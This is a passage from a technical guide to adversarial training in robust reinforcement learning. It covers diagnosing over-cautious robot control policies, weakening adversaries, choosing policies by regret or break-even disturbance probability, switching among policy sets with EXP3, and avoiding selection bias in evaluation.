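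Testing with random disturbances shows how the policy will perform in ordinary use. To look for the worst case, the designer has to train a new adversary against the frozen policy at each strength. Wu and colleagues do this at the end of training, when they freeze the policy and let the adversary keep learning.

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger sweep, with 20 algorithms and 220 kinds and sizes of disturbance. They rescaled returns so that fixed reference returns for each task score 0 and 100. Robust methods led ordinary ones by 10.3 points at the mildest of four disturbance levels and by 5.1 at the most severe. If these methods mainly traded nominal return for protection, their lead should have grown with the disturbance. Some of the lead may therefore come from better training in general, and some from differences in the amount of training, since each algorithm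 used its own prescribed amount.

The sweep should also include kinds of disturbance not used in training. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a method designed for false observations also did best when the disturbance changed the actions. When several disturbances occurred together, even the strongest robust policies fell below half their nominal scores.

### Training a fresh protagonist

If a fresh protagonist also does badly against the frozen adversary, the adversary is probably too strong. In the route example at ε = 0.40, more training could not make crossing worthwhile. If the fresh protagonist does well, the joint training is more likely to have caused the timidity. At ε = 0.25, for instance, a protagonist could earn 2.0 by taking the detour, so one that stays put has not found the solution.

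A beginner can fail where a skilled protagonist would succeed, so the designer should train two protagonists, one starting from random parameters and the other from the ordinary policy. If only the second succeeds, the adversary's final strength may be fine, and it is worth trying to increase that strength gradually before lowering the adversary's budget.

The frozen adversary may also be a poor opponent. Once the original protagonist stays put, the adversary's reward no longer depends on what it does on the bridge, so its behavior there may become arbitrary. It's safer to repeat the test with copies of the adversary saved before the protagonist began staying put.

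Success against one frozen adversary doesn't prove that the fresh protagonist is robust. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained one simulated player to defeat another, then fine-tuned the loser against that opponent. A newly trained opponent could still beat the fine-tuned player, although it had to trip the player up instead of confusing it. The designer should therefore train a new adversary, at the original budget, against the fresh protagonist. If the fresh protagonist still clearly outscores the timid policy, this is strong evidence that the joint training failed.

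### Weakening the adversary

The designer should change one limit at a time. Fine-tuning should start from the ordinary policy or from a copy saved before the protagonist stopped attempting the task, because a policy that stands still gains little experience of the task. A second copy of the same starting policy should train for the same number of extra steps with the adversary at its old strength. If both copies improve equally, the improvement came from the extra training rather than from weakening the adversary.

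Mixing is a convenient first adjustment because the adversary's share is a single number. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes collecting half the training data with the adversary on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Changing the share linearly during training made the policies more robust, particularly on Ant. On HalfCheetah, the adversary took part in all data collection, so the best share differs between robots. These adversaries falsified observations, so the best shares may be different for an adversary that pushes the robot.

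Another option is to train against a group of adversaries and maximise the average return against the k most harmful ones, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* proposes. In the route example, suppose four adversaries have strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At k = 1, only the return against the strongest adversary counts, so the agent stays put. At k = 2, the detour averages 0.40 against the two strongest, so the agent crosses. Averaging over several adversaries prevents a single extreme one from determining the policy, but it doesn't help if most of the group is too strong.

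### Signs and likely causes

The table lists five signs of over-caution or a badly chosen adversary. The suggested limits are starting points, and no published experiment has compared them for each sign.

| Sign | Likely cause | Limit to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still at every test strength | Doing nothing beats every attempt at the full budget | Smaller budget, or fewer strikes if strong disturbances are rare | Published: robust value iteration avoids the goal in the grid of Schott and colleagues |
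| Ending the episode early | Impossible tasks combined with a penalty per step | Feasibility rule | Published: Lava World, from Lanier and colleagues |
| Excess effort | Strong disturbances that cost the adversary little | Higher price on disturbances | Mostly inference: Pinto and colleagues describe a cart that must speed up to save its pole |
| Critic scores all actions alike | Adversary can ruin the return whatever the protagonist does | Rule that preserves part of the return | Schott and colleagues prove the effect for exact values; its use as a test of a learned critic is inference |
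| Robustness only at the trained strength | Adversary always used the same strength | Varied or state-dependent strengths | Published: Schott and colleagues, for false observations on one robot |

Each sign can have other causes. Two of Godbout and colleagues' agents stopped at a wall even though their adversary could not change anything, so poor exploration can also make a robot stand still. An agent may end episodes early because doing so earns more reward. The designer can check for this by training an agent without an adversary.

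A critic's scores may be close together because a single action rarely matters much when the robot acts many times a second. The designer can measure the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored actions in a sample of states and compare it with the gap in the ordinary policy's critic. A much smaller gap in the adversarially trained critic suggests that the adversary has removed the differences the protagonist could learn from.

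Excess effort may not show up in the return. When Chen and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer, a policy trained with randomised dynamics matched the best method's task performance of 99.6%. But none of its episodes stayed within the limit on joint strain, compared with 84% for the best method. This training had no adversary, but the result shows why the designer should measure effort separately. In Pinto and colleagues' pole-balancing task, the extra speed could also send the cart out of bounds.

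### Three selection rules

After trying several settings, the designer will have a table of returns like the one above. One rule is to choose the policy with the highest nominal return among those whose return under disturbance meets a set floor. With a floor of 1 at a strength of 0.3, the designer would choose the detour. With a floor of 4 at a strength of 0.1, the designer would choose the bridge. No policy meets a floor of 2 at a strength of 0.3, so the designer would have to find a better policy or accept a lower floor. This rule suits a machine that must meet a safety requirement.

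Andam and colleagues build a similar rule into training by giving robustness more weight whenever the estimated loss under attack exceeds its limit. Of the limits they tried, 20% of nominal return gave the most consistent results. Because the limit applies to an estimate, the actual loss can exceed it, and a designer who needs a guaranteed minimum return still has to test for it. With the 20% limit, the RaC-Radial policies lost 37% of their nominal return on HalfCheetah and 43% on Hopper under the most harmful attacks.

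Another rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, measuring regret at each test strength against the best candidate. In the table above, the maximum regret is 5.68 for the bridge, 4 for the detour and 10 for staying put, so the rule selects the detour. If the tests had stopped at a strength of 0.2, the bridge's maximum regret would have been 2.56, and the rule would have selected the bridge. The rule requires no estimate of how often disturbances occur, but its result depends on the strongest disturbance the designer includes.

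If that frequency is known, a weighted average is more informative. Let q now be the probability that an episode is disturbed, and suppose that ε = 0.3 whenever it is. The average returns are

bridge: 10(1 − q) − 3.14q = 10 − 13.14q

detour: 6(1 − q) + 1.2q = 6 − 4.8q.

They are equal at q ≈ 0.48, so the detour is better only if nearly half of all episodes are disturbed. In general, the break-even probability is

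q = L / (L + G),

where L is the nominal return that the more cautious policy gives up and G is its gain under disturbance. The next table applies this formula to results from Nie and colleagues and Andam and colleagues.

| Cautious policy and alternative | L | G | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: action adversary, ordinary TD3 (Nie) | 290 | 185 | 0.61 |
| Walker2d: action adversary, ordinary TD3 (Nie) | 1337 | 330 | 0.80 |
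| Hopper: RaC-Radial, SA-Reg (Andam) | 938 | 359 | 0.72 |
| Walker2d: RaC-Radial, SA-Reg (Andam) | 544 | 4243 | 0.11 |

On Walker2d, RaC-Radial is worth choosing even if only one episode in nine meets the strongest attack. The policies trained against an action adversary are worth choosing only if most episodes do. (Their true break-even values may be higher still, because the figures combine the better scores of two methods.)

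The designer may know q only roughly. Both averages are linear in q, so the comparison between them depends only on the mean of q. If q is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, its mean is 0.45 and the bridge is slightly better, assuming the reward fully reflects the harm of a fall.

### Keeping several policies

A designer can leave the choice of policy until the system is in use. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) train a small set of policies against false observations and choose among them as returns come in.

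The method adds policies to the set one at a time. Each new policy trains with an attacker, and both are rewarded according to how far the new policy's return exceeds the best return of any existing policy against the same attacker. The attacker therefore looks for conditions that the set handles badly compared with what is possible, rather than those that do the most harm.

In use, the program selects policies with EXP3, a standard algorithm for choosing among options whose rewards may change. It draws a policy at random at the start of each episode. It then divides the episode's return by the probability of having drawn that policy, adds the result to the policy's running total, and gives policies with higher totals more weight in later draws. The division compensates for some policies getting fewer trials.

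The table compares a set of five policies with WocaR-PPO, the strongest earlier method in most of the tests. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under four kinds of attack.

| Task | WocaR-PPO | Set of five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3616 / 2390 | 3652 / 2526 |
| Walker2d | 4156 / 2722 | 6319 / 5803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6032 / 4269 | 7095 / 4411 |
| Ant | 5596 / 3164 | 5769 / 4312 |

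The set scored higher in every cell, but the Walker2d result is uncertain. The paper describes its main scores as medians of 21 trained agents, yet an appendix gives the Walker2d median under the strongest attack as 4,239 instead of 5,803. The appendix figure matches the score of WocaR-PPO's best run, so it may be a copying error.

To check whether switching alone explained the gain, Liu and colleagues applied the same selection method to three policies from earlier work. On Walker2d, these policies scored 4,193 without an attack and 3,158 under the worst attack, far below the new set. The way they built the set therefore mattered more than the switching. A new set of just three policies beat the earlier methods, and seven policies did better than five.

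The method takes up to 800 episodes to find the best policy against an unknown attacker. With K policies, T episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, its average shortfall per episode, compared with the best policy in the set, is at most

2H · √(K ln K / T).

For five policies and 800 episodes, the bound is 20% of the highest possible return. Lowering it to 5% would take about 12,900 episodes, which is practical for a game-playing program but not for a robot that breaks when it falls.

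Past returns are useful only if conditions persist. Liu and colleagues tested their method on Ant against attackers that switched on and off, and it had a higher average return than two earlier methods. But if each episode is disturbed independently with probability q, earlier returns don't help predict the next episode, and the program can at best settle on the policy with the highest average.

A warning before the episode would help much more. In the route example at q = 0.48, an agent that always took the bridge or always took the detour would average about 3.7. If a signal showed in advance whether the episode would be disturbed, the agent could take the better route each time and average 5.8. A weather forecast or a load sensor may therefore improve results more than a learning rule.

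The set of policies can also become too large to train. Liu and colleagues describe a problem with two states, two actions and H steps, where any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies leaves a gap of at least 0.25 against some attacker. For ten steps, that means 1,024 policies. Their experiments needed far fewer, but training still took about twice as long as with earlier methods.

### How selection misleads

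Results from a few random starts can reverse a ranking. Under the strongest attack on Hopper, the median score was 2,896 for Liu and colleagues' 21 agents and 2,579 for WocaR-PPO. Their best runs rank in the opposite order, with scores of 3,057 and 3,284 respectively. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs averages 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 21 averages 1.9, so comparing best runs also favors the method that was run more often.

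More test episodes don't show how much results vary between training runs. Andam and colleagues tested each policy for 1,000 episodes per attack, which measures that policy well, but they trained with only three random starts per setting. A designer who will deploy one particular policy needs many tests of it, while someone choosing a training budget for future use needs many training runs.

A weak test adversary makes fragile policies look safe. ATLA-PPO alternates between training a policy and training an adversary that falsifies the policy's observations. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Ant, a policy trained this way scored 5,366 under random errors, 3,765 under one learned attack and 220 under another, all with the same perturbation budget. A designer who stopped at the milder learned attack would have missed the almost complete failure under the stronger one.

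Such a mistake favors the bolder policy. In the route example, suppose disturbed episodes have ε = 0.3 but the test adversary learns to use only half of that. The bridge then appears to earn 2.28 when disturbed and the detour 3.60, which moves the break-even probability from 0.48 to 0.75. At q = 0.6 the designer would choose the bridge, although the detour is better by 1.0 on average. But finding strong attacks takes a lot of computing. Andam and colleagues needed about 1,400 processor-hours to train all the attackers for one method on one task.

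Scores also look too good when the designer tunes the budget on the same disturbances used in the final report. Andam and colleagues tested several trained agents under the full set of attacks and reported the one that did best. Their main results for RaC-SA, a related method, also use a different limit on each task (50% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker2d). Each limit was the one that scored best on that task under one of the reported attacks. With a limit of 20% on every task, the scores under that attack would have been 8% lower on HalfCheetah and 6% lower on Walker2d. The bias from this choice was therefore small, but it could be much larger with noisier scores or more settings.

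The designer should keep a separate group of disturbances for the final test, including some kinds and combinations not used in tuning, and should fix the policy, the budget and the selection rule before running that test. If a disappointing result leads to more tuning, those disturbances have become tuning data, and the next final test needs new ones.
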